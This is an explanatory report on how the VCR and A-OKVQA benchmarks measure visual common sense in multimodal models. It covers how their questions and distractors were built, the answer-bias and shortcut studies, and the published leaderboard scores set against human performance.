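# What the VCR and A-OKVQA benchmarks measure about visual common sense in multimodal models

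## What the two benchmarks ask of a model

A multimodal model is an AI system that takes in pictures as well as text. Researchers test these models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and report the share a model gets right. VCR (Visual Commonsense Reasoning, 2018) and A-OKVQA (2022) test visual common sense, which is the ability to use everyday knowledge to infer things from an image that it does not directly show, such as causes, people's intentions and roles, and what is likely to happen next.

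Recognition only identifies what is in view, such as a person, a plate or a cup. *From Recognition to Cognition* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced VCR, opens with a film still and a question that requires more than this. Three people are eating together in a diner, a fourth is serving them, and one of the three is pointing at another while looking at the server. The question is "Why is [person4] pointing at [person1]?" The right answer is that he is telling the server, [person3], that [person1] ordered the pancakes. The picture doesn't show anyone ordering, so a viewer has to notice the pointing hand, the direction of the man's gaze and the food on its way to the table, and has to know that servers often lose track of who ordered what.

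Alongside the right answer, the benchmark offers three wrong ones, called distractors: that the man has just told a joke, that he feels accusatory towards [person1], and that he is giving [person1] directions. All three are plausible reasons for pointing at somebody, and only the scene makes them unlikely. Combining the image and the text to reach an answer that neither gives alone is called cross-modal inference.

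A-OKVQA has shorter items. In one example from *A-OKVQA* (Schwenk, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2022), an old man sits on a small motorised cart, and the question is what the seated man has trouble doing. The options are riding, breathing, walking and magic. The answer is walking, which follows from seeing the cart in the picture and knowing that people use such carts when they have trouble walking.

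### VCR: film stills and two rounds of choices

Zellers and colleagues took their images from film clips, because people can often work out what is happening in a film from a single frame. They kept a frame only if an object detector, a program that finds and outlines things in a picture, found at least two people, and at least three objects (people included) with high confidence. Each outlined person or object then got a tag such as [person2], and the questions, answers and rationales use these tags instead of phrases like "the woman on the right". The model therefore doesn't have to work out who a description refers to, but it still has to make the inference about that person.

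The model answers in two rounds. It first chooses among four answers. It then receives the question with the correct answer and chooses among four rationales, each offered as a reason the answer is right. In the diner example, the right rationale is that the server is bringing food and may not know whose order is whose. One wrong rationale, that [person1] has the pancakes in front of him, mentions pancakes, as the correct answer does. The wrong options in both rounds come from Adversarial Matching, which reuses the correct answers to other questions.

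Three scores come out of this:

- Q→A is the share of questions on which the model picks the right answer.
- QA→R is the share on which it picks the right rationale when it has the correct answer in front of it.
- Q→AR is the share on which it gets both right for the same question.

Each round has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on Q→A, 25% on QA→R, and 6.25% on Q→AR, where both choices must be correct. Because the second round supplies the correct answer, QA→R does not measure why a model chose its own answer in the first round. Zellers and colleagues trained a separate model for each round.

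VCR holds about 290,000 questions on 110,000 stills. *From Recognition to Cognition* (2018), the longer preprint of the same paper, lists 212,923 questions for training, 26,534 for validation (checking a model during development) and 25,263 for testing. Zellers and colleagues held back the rest for a later blind evaluation. Each film appears in only one portion, so a model cannot benefit from having seen the same characters in training. Answers average about seven and a half words and rationales about sixteen, which is long for a benchmark of this type.

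The preprint also sorts the questions by the kind of inference they call for.

| Type | Share | Some of the cue words | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 38% | why, how come | Why is [person11] wearing sunglasses inside? |
| Activity | 24% | doing, playing | What are [person1] and [person2] doing? |
| Temporal | 13% | before, after, next | What will [person6] do after unpacking the groceries? |
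| Mental | 8% | feeling, thinking | What is [person3] thinking while [person5] shakes his hand? |
| Role | 7% | relation, occupation | What is [person1]'s relation to [person4]? |
| Scene | 5% | where, near | Where is [person1] now? |
| Hypothetical | 5% | if, would | What would happen if [person3] fell asleep? |

These shares are rough because Zellers and colleagues got them by searching for the cue words. A question about why someone feels embarrassed, for example, counts as an explanation although it is just as much about a state of mind. The activity row needs the most caution because answering "What are they doing?" can require real inference about a scene or little more than recognition, and the wording of the question doesn't show which.

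### A-OKVQA: everyday photographs and short answers

A-OKVQA grew out of visual question answering (VQA), in which a model answers free-form questions about photographs. Most questions in the early VQA sets were about counts, colours and the names of objects. Marino, Rastegari and colleagues (2019) examined 10,000 of these questions for which crowd workers had estimated the age needed to answer. By those estimates, a child of ten or younger could answer more than 78% of them. In response, the researchers built OK-VQA (Outside Knowledge VQA), a set of 14,055 open-ended questions that require some fact from beyond the picture. In one, the model must name the American president associated with the teddy bear in the picture.

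Getting to "Teddy Roosevelt" mostly requires looking something up. Schwenk and colleagues, whose team included two of the people behind OK-VQA, found that the older set was biased towards such simple lookup and that most of its questions required little reasoning. They built A-OKVQA (the A is for "augmented") to require more common sense. The two sets share no question-image pairs, according to the Allen Institute for AI's *OK-VQA* project page.

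A-OKVQA has 24,903 questions on about 23,700 photographs from COCO, a large public collection of everyday scenes with several objects in each. Around 17,100 questions are for training, 1,100 for validation and 6,700 for testing. Anyone can score validation answers locally using the Allen Institute for AI's *A-OKVQA* repository, while test answers go to a leaderboard. A score near 80% on the 1,100 validation questions has a margin of error of a little over two percentage points either way, compared with about half a point on VCR's validation set, so small differences between models on A-OKVQA's validation questions mean little.

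Each question comes in two formats. In the multiple-choice format, the model picks one of four short options. In the direct-answer format, it sees no options and writes a short answer, which a program compares with ten answers that people gave. The scoring rule comes from VQA. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, a survey of multimodal benchmarks (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025), states it as min(n/3, 1), where n is the number of people who gave the same answer as the model, so an answer that matches at least three people's answers gets full marks.

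The scoring can give odd results. The first question in the copy of the dataset on the model-sharing site Hugging Face is what a man standing by some bags is waiting for. The options are a skateboarder, a train, a delivery and a cab, and the correct answer is the cab. Among the ten free answers, "cab", "taxi" and "ride" appear twice each, and the others once. A model that writes "cab" therefore gets two thirds of a point, the highest score possible for a free answer to this question, while the same answer gets a full point in multiple choice.

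Each training question also has three rationales, written by different people. Unlike the rationales in VCR, these are for training and explanation. In the standard test, a model doesn't see rationales or have to choose one, so an A-OKVQA score measures only its answers.

Schwenk and colleagues had annotators label 1,000 test questions by which of four types of knowledge they required. Commonsense knowledge concerns human social behaviour, for example that many doughnuts in a cart are probably for sale. Visual knowledge is about how things look, such as the muted colours that people associate with the 1950s. Knowledge-base questions require facts one could find in a reference work. Physical knowledge is what people learn by living in the world, for instance that shade is cooler. Most questions required commonsense or visual knowledge, though Schwenk and colleagues acknowledge that the line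 between these two is sometimes unclear.

A-OKVQA questions vary widely in practice. One of the items displayed on Hugging Face is "What animals are these?", with the options llama, donkey, sheep and horse, which tests recognition. Another, about which team won a sport's championship in 2019, requires recognising baseball and knowing a fact. Neither has much to do with visual common sense as defined above, so overall accuracy on A-OKVQA averages over different abilities. Text benchmarks have the same problem. In *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?*, Do, Li and colleagues (2024) re-labelled two well-known commonsense question sets and found that a large portion of the items did not concern common sense, and that language models did worse on the items that did. The gap may not run the same way on A-OKVQA, where the best model that Schwenk and colleagues tested did better on commonsense questions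 than on knowledge-base ones, with direct-answer scores of 39.8% and 25.2%.

VCR covers a narrower range of subjects than A-OKVQA. Its images come from films and all include people, and nearly all its questions are about what those people are doing, want or will do. Schwenk and colleagues compared how varied the two benchmarks' questions are by representing each question's meaning as a list of numbers and measuring the average distance between pairs. A-OKVQA scored 0.86 and VCR 0.71, partly because VCR repeats questions like "What is going to happen next?" However, VCR has more than ten times as many questions, and only VCR scores rationales.

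### The models and their scores

Four kinds of model recur in the evidence on these benchmarks.

Text-only language models cannot take in a picture, so their scores indicate how well a model can do from the words alone. BERT, which Google released in 2018, turns a passage into numbers that a further layer can use. For VCR, Zellers and colleagues paired the question with each answer, trained BERT to score the pairs, and took the highest-scoring answer as its choice. They replaced the person tags with gender-neutral names such as Casey and Riley so that the text read like ordinary English. GPT-3, from OpenAI, continues a given text. Schwenk and colleagues showed it ten solved A-OKVQA questions and then a new one, and for multiple choice they took the option closest in meaning to what GPT-3 wrote.

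CLIP, also from OpenAI, matches images with text. It has one network for images and one for text, trained on captioned pictures to place an image and a fitting caption close together in a shared vector space. To answer a multiple-choice question, it picks the option nearest to the image, which it can do without seeing the question. It does not generate text or work through intermediate steps.

UNITER and VILLA, both from 2020, are vision-language transformers, built on the same type of network as BERT. They process words and image regions in one sequence, so their representation of a word like "pointing" can draw on the image region that shows the hand. VILLA is UNITER trained with small disturbances added to the inputs, chosen to make the model's predictions worse. Both models learned first from captioned images and then from each benchmark's training questions.

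Today's general multimodal models combine a large language model with an image encoder and answer in free text, on any subject. Examples include Qwen3-VL and InternVL3, which *MMCOMET* (2026) tested on VCR, and Google's Gemini. The *A-OKVQA* page in the documentation for EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, shows a typical prompt for such a model. The prompt contains the photograph, the question, four lettered options and an instruction to think step by step and end with the letter of the chosen option.

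A fine-tuned model has trained on the benchmark's own training questions. A zero-shot model has not, and a few-shot model gets only a handful of solved examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning can raise a score by teaching the model what right answers tend to look like. VCR has 212,923 training questions, and the correct answers to 82.7% of A-OKVQA's test questions appear among the options in that benchmark's training set. Zero-shot testing removes this advantage, but a general model may still have seen the benchmark questions, because both benchmarks are public and general models learn from enormous amounts of web data that outsiders mostly cannot inspect.

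Raw accuracies on different tasks are hard to compare, since guessing earns 25% on one and 6.25% on another. The chance-corrected score puts them on one scale, where guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1:

(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

R2C, the model that Zellers and colleagues built to accompany VCR, scored 65.1% on Q→A. Its chance-corrected score is (0.651 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or about 0.53, which means it covered a little over half the distance from guessing to a perfect score. The correction barely changes direct-answer scores, because a random reply is hardly ever right. It also removes only the effect of blind guessing, so a model can still raise its corrected score by learning which answers are common or which option sounds most sensible.

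### What a high score would have to mean

A model that picks the pancakes in the diner example may have combined the hand, the gaze and the server with some knowledge of restaurants, or it may have matched the word "pancakes" to a picture of a breakfast table without using the question. In the second case it relied on a shortcut, which is a pattern in the data that gives the right answer without the intended inference. A single correct choice does not show whether a model used one. *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026) notes that multimodal models now do well on visual reasoning benchmarks, but that it remains unclear how much of their reasoning depends on the image.

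Shortcuts are hard to distinguish from common sense, though. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) objects that models can answer questions in existing benchmarks from frequent co-occurrences, such as camels with deserts. But knowing what usually goes with what is a good part of common sense. Someone who had never seen the photograph of the man on the cart might still use common sense to choose walking over breathing or magic, while sight alone is enough to name the horses in a field. This report examines the claim that a model combines the two, and accuracy supports that claim only on questions that neither sight nor common sense could answer alone.

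A high score on VCR or A-OKVQA shows cross-modal inference only if several conditions hold. The questions must require inference, which the one about the horses does not. They must also be hard to answer from the text alone, and the right option must be hard to identify from the picture without the question. The model should choose the same answer when the options are reworded without changing their meaning, and it should still succeed when it has no options to choose from. It should also be able to tell a good reason for its answer from a bad one.

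## How the questions and wrong answers were made

A multiple-choice question can give away its answer. People who write wrong answers fall into habits, and a model trained on thousands of their questions can learn those habits instead of the subject. Zellers and colleagues give two examples from text benchmarks. In ROCStories, a model has to tell right endings to short stories from wrong ones, and it can reach 75% accuracy using stylistic features such as word choice and punctuation. In SNLI, a model has to label one sentence as following from another, contradicting it, or neither. Workers asked to contradict "A skateboarder is doing tricks" often wrote "Nobody is doing tricks", so the word "nobody" became a strong sign of a contradiction.

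Paid online workers wrote the questions and right answers for both VCR and A-OKVQA. Workers also wrote A-OKVQA's wrong answers, while VCR used an algorithm for its wrong answers. These choices still matter because researchers keep testing new models on the same answer options. For instance, *When Helpful Text Hurts* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from each benchmark.

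### Writing VCR's questions

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, received a film still with its people and objects outlined and numbered, along with a short description of the scene. They wrote one to three questions per still, each with an answer and a rationale, for 22 cents a set. The instructions were to ask about higher-level actions rather than things like "What is [person1] wearing?" and to avoid questions and answers so generic that they would fit many images. Workers first had to pass a qualifying test. Zellers and colleagues, and later some of the best workers, reviewed samples of the work.

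Early on, some workers wrote detailed stories that had little to do with the image. Zellers and colleagues responded by requiring workers to rate each answer as likely (above 75% probability), possible or unlikely. This discouraged far-fetched answers, although they never used the ratings to remove any.

The scene description helped workers write questions about what happens next, but it also gave them information that a model looking at the still does not have. *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Natural Language Understanding and Generation* (2024) criticises VCR for this missing context and for taking each question, answer and rationale from one person, which makes them subjective.

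Some protection against this comes from the difficulty of the finished questions, which Zellers and colleagues tuned until other people got about 90% of them right. That protection is weaker than it sounds, because someone who would never have come up with the worker's answer may still pick it as the least bad of four.

### Adversarial Matching, step by step

Zellers and colleagues didn't want people to write the wrong answers, partly because of the cost and partly because of the habits described above. In an earlier method, Adversarial Filtering, a program generated them. But if people write all the right answers and a program writes all the wrong ones, a model may learn to distinguish human writing from machine writing.

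Adversarial Matching avoids both problems by using correct answers to other questions as wrong answers. Each correct answer or rationale appears four times in the dataset, once as the right option and three times as a distractor. Zellers and colleagues split the questions into 11 parts by film and matched separately within each part, so no test question has an option taken from a training question.

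An answer can't be reused unchanged for another question, because its object tags refer to the old image. For example, an answer about [person5] makes no sense for an image with only three people. So a program first rewrites the tags. With some probability it replaces a tag with one from the new question or its correct answer, and otherwise it picks a random object from the new image. This sometimes produces nonsense such as "[person1] is kissing [person1]". Zellers and colleagues accepted this because the program rewrites each answer separately for every question it might be paired with, and they expected the next step to favour the versions that made sense.

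The researchers also sorted the answers by pronoun before matching, putting those with female pronouns, male pronouns and neither into separate groups. Otherwise, if the right answer used "she" and the distractors used "he", a model would only have to work out whether the person in question was a woman. The researchers divided the answers further by question type (who, what and so on), and the rationales by the general meaning of the question and answer. The groups held about 3,000 examples each, which also kept the computation manageable, since the method compares every question in a group with every answer in it.

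Each possible pairing then gets a weight:

W(i,j) = log P_rel(q_i, r_j) + λ log(1 − P_sim(r_i, r_j))

Here q_i is a question, r_i is its correct answer, and r_j is the correct answer to another question that might be used as a wrong answer to q_i. For rationales, q_i is the question together with its correct answer, and r_i and r_j are rationales.

P_rel is the estimated probability that the candidate r_j is a valid response to the question q_i. Zellers and colleagues estimated it with BERT, which they trained on VCR's own text. They paired questions with their real answers a quarter of the time and with random answers otherwise, and trained the model to classify each pair as real or random. A high P_rel means that the candidate sounds like a reasonable reply.

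P_sim is the estimated probability that the candidate means the same as the right answer, or that one of them implies the other. Implication matters because if "he is eating pancakes" is right, then "he is eating" is right too. The estimate comes from an older language model, ESIM with ELMo word representations. Zellers and colleagues trained it on sentence pairs from SNLI and a similar collection, and on sentences translated into German and back to get paraphrases. They ran it in both directions, from candidate to right answer and the reverse, and kept the higher score.

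The last step is maximum-weight bipartite matching. The weights form a grid with a row for each question and a column for each answer. The algorithm selects one cell in every row and every column so that the total weight is as high as possible. This gives each question one distractor and uses each answer as a distractor once. Zellers and colleagues repeated this to get three distractors per question. Each time, they compared candidates with both the right answer and any distractors already assigned to the question, so that the distractors would also differ from one another.

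Because each matching uses every answer once as a wrong answer, it can't give a vague one like "they are friends" to all of the hundreds of questions it would fit. That stops models from learning that vague answers are usually wrong, but it also means that some questions get leftover answers that may fit them less well.

### Choosing λ

The number λ sets how heavily similarity counts against a candidate. In an invented example, the question is why [person1] is holding a menu, and the right answer is that he is deciding what to order. Candidate X, "He is hiding his face from someone", is fairly relevant and means something else. Candidate Y, "He is choosing a meal", is more relevant but means nearly the same as the right answer. Suppose the two models score them as follows.

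| Candidate | Relevance | Similarity | Weight at λ = 0.1 | Weight at λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: hiding his face | 0.8 | 0.05 | −0.23 | −0.22 |
| Y: choosing a meal | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.34 | −0.13 |

The logarithms are natural ones, and a weight closer to zero is better. At λ = 0.1, Y's weight is log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1, or −0.105 − 0.230, and X wins. At λ = 0.01 the similarity penalty shrinks to a tenth of its size and Y wins, which would leave the question with two right answers. The switch happens at a λ of about 0.05. (In the real procedure the better weight doesn't settle the matter alone, since the matching maximises the total over all questions.)

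Zellers and colleagues used λ = 0.1 for answers and λ = 0.01 for rationales. To choose these values, they had workers solve 100 validation questions at each of several settings, then picked settings at which people scored roughly 90% but the questions were still hard for the relevance model. A score of 90% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about six points, so the tuning was coarse.

At 0.01 the similarity penalty is very weak. Even a candidate with a similarity of 0.99 loses only 0.046, about as much as it would lose if its relevance were 4.5% lower. This probably works for rationales because they are long, and different people rarely write ones that say the same thing. A high similarity score between two rationales may often be a mistake by the model.

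In *Dataset Bias Mitigation in Multiple-Choice Visual Question Answering and Beyond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) make nearly the opposite complaint. They argue that Adversarial Matching, to avoid distractors that are accidentally right, stresses dissimilarity so much that it discards the best ones. They also show that similarity scores can be unreliable. Changing "man" to "woman" in a description barely lowers its similarity to the original, while an accurate description of the same scene in different words scores much lower. This is a fair criticism of similarity models, but the claim that Adversarial Matching stresses dissimilarity too much is hard to reconcile with penalties of 0.1 and 0.01. The claim could still hold if the relevance model gave many candidates nearly the same score, because then even a small penalty would decide between them.

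### What the options give away on their own

Recycling answers should stop a model from recognising the right option by how it is written. Each answer appears four times and is right once, so on its own it has a 25% chance of being right. To check this, Zellers and colleagues trained BERT on the options without the image or the question, and did the same with four older benchmarks. These use video clips or animated images, and people wrote the wrong answers for them. The older benchmarks have five options per question, so guessing scores 20% rather than 25%, and the last column corrects for that.

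| Benchmark | Training questions | Options-only accuracy | Chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TVQA | 122,039 | 45.0% | 0.31 |
| MovieQA | 9,848 | 33.8% | 0.17 |
| PororoQA | 7,530 | 43.1% | 0.29 |
| TGIF-QA | 73,179 | 45.8% | 0.32 |
| VCR, Q→A | 212,923 | 27.6% | 0.03 |
| VCR, QA→R | 212,923 | 26.3% | 0.02 |

VCR does far better than the older benchmarks, and its size doesn't explain the difference. When Zellers and colleagues trained BERT on only 9,848 VCR questions, to match MovieQA, it scored 25.5% on answers and 25.3% on rationales. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Adversarial Matching, because the older benchmarks differ from VCR in subject and format as well as in who wrote the distractors. Still, a gap this large is hard to explain by subject matter.

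The 27.6% is slightly above chance, and with over 26,000 validation questions, the difference isn't luck. One possible cause is that the program rewrites the tags in distractors, while right answers keep the tags their writers gave them. A distractor such as "[person1] is kissing [person1]" looks suspicious even without the question.

Wang and colleagues later got a very different result. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on VCR's options alone, and it scored 51.84% on answers and 58.39% on rationales. Corrected for chance, that is 0.36 and 0.45, both higher than what BERT managed on any of the older benchmarks. (Nobody should read this as a ranking, since a stronger model might do better on those too.)

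Both results can be right. The 25% guarantee applies to each option taken alone, not to the four as a set, and the BERT model appears to have scored the options one at a time. The same program chose all the distractors to suit the question, without access to the image, whereas the right answer came from a person looking at the still. A model that compares the options may be able to identify the right answer as the odd one out.

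Wang and colleagues give this sort of explanation, based on similarity among the distractors. They used a program to measure how close sentences are in meaning, and found an average similarity of 0.36 among a question's distractors and 0.31 between the distractors and the right answer. This is consistent with the step that keeps distractors apart, because sentences can share a topic without implying each other. But a gap of 0.05 looks small for such a large effect. Wang and colleagues also made new options, partly with ChatGPT, that brought the right answers closer to the distractors. A model retrained on these and shown only the options still scored 46.52%. Similarity among the distractors is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although ChatGPT's way of writing could have added a new cue.

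The 27.6% figure is therefore good evidence that answers in VCR don't look right or wrong on their own, but it doesn't show that the options as a group are free of clues. The survey by Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj still lists Adversarial Matching as the benchmark's protection against bias. The weakness should matter mostly for fine-tuned models, since RoBERTa had to learn the pattern from VCR's training questions.

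Like VCR, the text-only benchmark *QASC* (2019) uses correct answers to other questions as distractors, so that the options alone won't reveal the right one. It takes these distractors from the most dissimilar questions, to reduce the risk that one is also correct, and then uses BERT to discard the easy ones. VCR selects relevant answers from the start and relies on its similarity model to exclude any that are also correct.

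### What the question gives away

Recycling does much less to remove clues that come from comparing an answer with its question. Each answer is right a quarter of the time across the whole dataset, but for any particular question, the right answer was written for that question and the wrong ones were written for others. People who write full-sentence replies tend to repeat words from the question. *A Case Study of the Shortcut Effects in Visual Commonsense Reasoning* (Ye and Kovashka, 2021) gives the example "What does [person1] think of [person2]'s dress?" The right answer is that [person1] thinks [person2] looks stunning in her dress. The distractors are "She does not approve", a remark about girls liking make-up, and one about somebody being followed in a store. Only the right answer mentions a dress, so nobody needs to see the still to pick it.

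Ye and Kovashka found that in about two thirds of VCR's questions, the right option shares the most tags with the question. Rationales have the same problem. Li, Guo and colleagues give one example in *Do Vision-Language Transformers Exhibit Visual Commonsense?* (2023), where only the correct rationale mentions [person3].

Wang and colleagues exploited this with a simple rule that picks the option sharing the most words and short phrases with the question. The rule needs no training and ignores the image, but it got 66.29% of VCR's validation questions right. Zellers and colleagues' own model, R2C, scored 63.8% on the same questions using the image.

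P_rel favours distractors that sound like replies to the question, which should in principle have prevented this. But the program can only choose from about 3,000 answers that people wrote about other films, and few of them will be about one person's opinion of another's dress. Rewriting the tags can make a borrowed answer refer to the right people, but it doesn't change the rest of the sentence. The relevance model was also the smaller version of BERT, because the larger one was too slow for so many comparisons. A stronger model may give low scores to distractors that this one rated as plausible in 2018. Even the BERT that Zellers and colleagues trained on questions and options without images scored 53.8% on answers and 64.1% on rationales, far above the options-only figures.

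Rationales may also be easy to guess from text because the method makes the four options differ in meaning. When four reasons for the same conclusion are very different, some will be better than others. In MovieQA the options are often near copies of each other, such as "Thommo and his IRA squad" and "Quinn and his IRA squad", so a model can't choose between them by how sensible they sound.

P_rel and P_sim also don't use the image, so a distractor can mention things that aren't in it. Wang and colleagues had three annotators go through 100 VCR questions and count the words and phrases in each option that were unrelated to the image or the question. Distractors averaged 1.14 and right answers 0.18. If an option mentions a computer and there isn't one in the still, a model can rule it out by recognition alone, without knowing the question. A distractor can also be true of the image, since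 the similarity model only compares it with the right answer's text. The human trials would have revealed this second problem if it were common, but not distractors that are too easy, because those only raise people's scores.

How much full models depend on these clues is a separate question. Wang and colleagues selected about 2,700 validation questions on which three models given only part of the input all failed to choose the right answer with any confidence. One model received only the options, one received the question and options, and one received the image and options. The right and wrong options also had to overlap about equally with the question and image. UNITER scored 76.72% on the full validation set and 74.99% on this selection. This small drop suggests that most of its score doesn't come from clues that one of the three models could use alone. The word-counting rule fell to 48.70%,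 still well above chance, so the selection doesn't fully remove the clue that rule uses.

### Writing and filtering A-OKVQA's questions

Schwenk and colleagues put their effort into the questions rather than the wrong answers. Their 437 workers, also from Mechanical Turk, had to write questions that met four criteria:

- Answering requires looking at the image.
- It requires some commonsense or specialised knowledge.
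- It requires some thinking beyond recognising an object.
- The question is not too similar to earlier ones.

To help with the last criterion, Schwenk and colleagues showed each worker four similar images at a time, for example four baseball games, and asked for questions about two of them. Someone who has just asked about the pitcher will probably ask about something else in the next image. Before submitting a question, workers also had to look at the five most similar questions already in the collection and rephrase theirs if it was too close. There was no fixed limit on similarity, so workers used their own judgement.

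Schwenk and colleagues then filtered out easy questions with Pythia, a model that had won a VQA competition in 2018 and had been trained on ordinary questions about photographs. They removed any question for which Pythia picked the correct option. Three other workers then read each remaining question, and it stayed only if most of them agreed that it met the criteria. In all, 37,687 questions failed, or 60% of those from workers who had passed the qualifying test. Most of the rejected questions only required people to recognise a common object, count something or name a colour, or could be answered without the image.

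The Pythia filter removed much of what the older VQA sets had tested, but it relied on a single model from 2018. A question passes if Pythia gets it wrong for any reason, including failure to recognize what is in the image. "What animals are these?", the recognition question mentioned earlier, is in the published dataset, so it passed both Pythia and the three readers. This kind of filtering also makes the benchmark hardest for models similar to the one used as the filter. A later model with better recognition could answer many of the remaining questions without any more common sense than Pythia had.

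The human readers instead checked whether a question seems to need the picture. People are not very good at judging whether a language model would need it. The question about the man on the cart, for instance, seems to need the photograph but is easy to guess without it. None of the four criteria is about the answer options, so a question may meet them all and still become easy once there are only four options to choose from.

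Schwenk and colleagues also checked A-OKVQA's answers when they collected rationales. They first asked the workers to confirm the correct answer or give their own, and dropped questions on which people disagreed. A separate group of workers then supplied nine more free answers per question. These steps protect A-OKVQA better than VCR against one writer's odd ideas. Still, *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Natural Language Understanding and Generation* reports wrong answers, unanswerable questions, unclear wording and questions that need neither image nor outside knowledge in the datasets it examined, which include A-OKVQA.

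### A-OKVQA's options and repeated answers

Crowd workers wrote A-OKVQA's distractors, so the benchmark lacks the balance that VCR gets from reusing right answers as wrong ones. A word can be the right answer more often than it is a distractor, and a model can learn which words those are. Schwenk and colleagues tested a simple version of this by always choosing the option that had most often been the right answer in training. This scored 30.33% on the test set without the question or the image, or 0.07 after correcting for chance.

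This leak is modest, and smaller than the one found in MovieQA using BERT. But counting is the crudest way to use the options, and Schwenk and colleagues' comparisons don't include a model trained on the options alone, so 30% is a lower bound. A different model could score much higher, as one did on VCR, raising the options-only score from 27.6% to 51.84%.

The procedure also didn't test whether the image and options were enough to identify the right answer without the question. *Mitigating Easy Option Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2025) found that models averaged 51.57% without the question and 61.11% with it across six VQA benchmarks. A worker inventing three wrong answers on the spot may well choose things that aren't in the picture, leaving the right answer as the only one that matches it.

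For most A-OKVQA test questions, the correct answer also occurs in the training set. The share is higher for validation questions, at 87.6%. This overlap doesn't seem to be a fault, because the answers average 1.3 words, and short answers such as "walking" and "train" fit many everyday photographs. A model that has seen "train" as a correct answer can't tell from that alone which new questions it fits. In VCR, by contrast, nearly every answer is a unique sentence.

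Still, the models Schwenk and colleagues tested did much better on answers that were common in the training data. In the direct-answer format, ViLBERT, another vision-language transformer from the same period as UNITER, scored 0% when the correct answer had appeared one to five times among the training answers and 35.91% when it had appeared more than 200 times. GPV-2, their best model, went from 10.16% to 44.69%. ViLBERT did poorly on rare answers partly because it could only choose from a fixed list of answers that had appeared at least twice in training. But GPV-2 writes its answers freely and had already learned about 10,000 visual concepts from web images, and it still scored over four times as high on the common answers. Rare answers may belong to harder questions, so memorising common answers may not explain the whole gap.

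Schwenk and colleagues also allowed validation and test questions to be closer to those in the training set. When they began collecting the validation and test sets, they emptied the list that workers checked for similar questions. A fine-tuned model may therefore have been trained on a near-identical question about a different photograph. This is harmless for a question like "What animals are these?", because the answer changes with the picture. It matters more when the same answer is right for most pictures that would prompt the question, as with the cart and "walking", because a model that learned the question and answer together in training can repeat the answer without making the inference.

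## What the published scores show

On VCR, the joint score for answers and rationales (Q→AR) rose from 44.0% in 2018 to 85.0% in 2024, matching the human score. On A-OKVQA's multiple-choice questions, the best reported accuracy rose from about 60% in 2022 to just over 90% in 2025.

These records are observational evidence. Each new model differed from earlier ones in design, size and training data at once, and its makers decided whether to report a score. The records are therefore good evidence that scores rose, but much weaker evidence of why they rose.

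### VCR from 2018 to 2024

Teams email their predictions for VCR's test questions to Rowan Zellers, who scores them for the leaderboard on the benchmark's website, *Visual Commonsense Reasoning*. The rules require a model to choose its answer before it uses the rationales, because the rationales contain hints about the right answer. Teams therefore submit rationale predictions for all four possible answers.

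The leaderboard has more than 120 entries. The ones below mark the main steps, along with GPT-4 and the human score.

| Date | Model | Q→A | QA→R | Q→AR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2018 | R2C | 65.1% | 67.3% | 44.0% |
| Sept 2019 | UNITER-large | 77.3% | 80.8% | 62.8% |
| June 2020 | ERNIE-ViL-large (Baidu) | 79.2% | 83.5% | 66.3% |
| Nov 2021 | MERLOT Reserve-Large (University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI) | 84.0% | 84.9% | 71.5% |
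| March 2023 | GPT-4, four examples | 73.5% | 75.4% | 56.2% |
| Sept 2023 | GPT4RoI | 89.4% | 91.0% | 81.6% |
| July 2024 | OV-Grounding | 91.4% | 92.8% | 85.0% |
| 2018 | People | 91.0% | 93.0% | 85.0% |

Nearly half of the total rise came in the first ten months, between R2C and UNITER, and progress then slowed. In November 2022 a Tencent model had the best score, 75.6%, and GPT4RoI beat it by six points the following September. Each score has a margin of error of about half a point, so gains of this size are too large to be due to chance.

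Smaller differences can come from computing power alone. The table shows single models, but some teams also submitted ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models. An ensemble of ten UNITER models scored 66.8%, and one of fifteen ERNIE-ViL models scored 70.5%. Each scored about four points higher than the corresponding single model, a gain slightly larger than the gap between the single UNITER and ERNIE-ViL models.

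The highest scores are the hardest to explain because the leaderboard lists the top three entries, including OV-Grounding and GPT4RoI, as anonymous and links to no paper or code for them. It also has no column for training data. OV-Grounding is the most recent entry, so the leaderboard doesn't cover any general multimodal models released since July 2024.

### Did GPT-4 see the pictures?

GPT-4's entry could be informative because the model had only four solved examples, while R2C had trained on more than 200,000 questions. The leaderboard describes the entry as an experiment by Zellers. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists him as an author, so he may have had access to a version of GPT-4 that accepted images, but the entry doesn't specify whether he used one.

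If GPT-4 saw only the text, its 56.2% is almost 16 points above the best entry labelled as text-only, and much of VCR can be answered without the film stills. If it also saw the stills, a general model with almost no practice on VCR beat R2C by 12 points but fell short of UNITER, a much smaller model trained on the benchmark. Unless we know whether GPT-4 saw the stills, its score is not evidence for or against cross-modal inference.

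### Have models caught up with people?

OV-Grounding's joint score equals the human score of 85%, but the human score is much less precise. Zellers and colleagues had five Mechanical Turk workers answer 200 test questions and five others choose the rationales, and counted the majority vote each time. With a sample of 200, a score of 85% has a margin of error of about five points, so the true human score could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 90%. GPT4RoI's 81.6% was already within that range, and OV-Grounding could be a few points behind or ahead of people.

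Testing the model on the same 200 questions would make the comparison more precise, because an unusually easy or hard sample would affect both scores. But the leaderboard gives only totals for the whole test set.

A majority vote also raises the human score. If five people each get 76% of questions right and make mistakes independently, their majority vote will be right about 91% of the time, which is the human score on Q→A. Real mistakes are not independent, since an unclear question can mislead several people at once, so the average worker probably did better than 76%. Still, the vote would normally be more accurate than a typical member of the group, and OV-Grounding may well be better at VCR than a typical worker.

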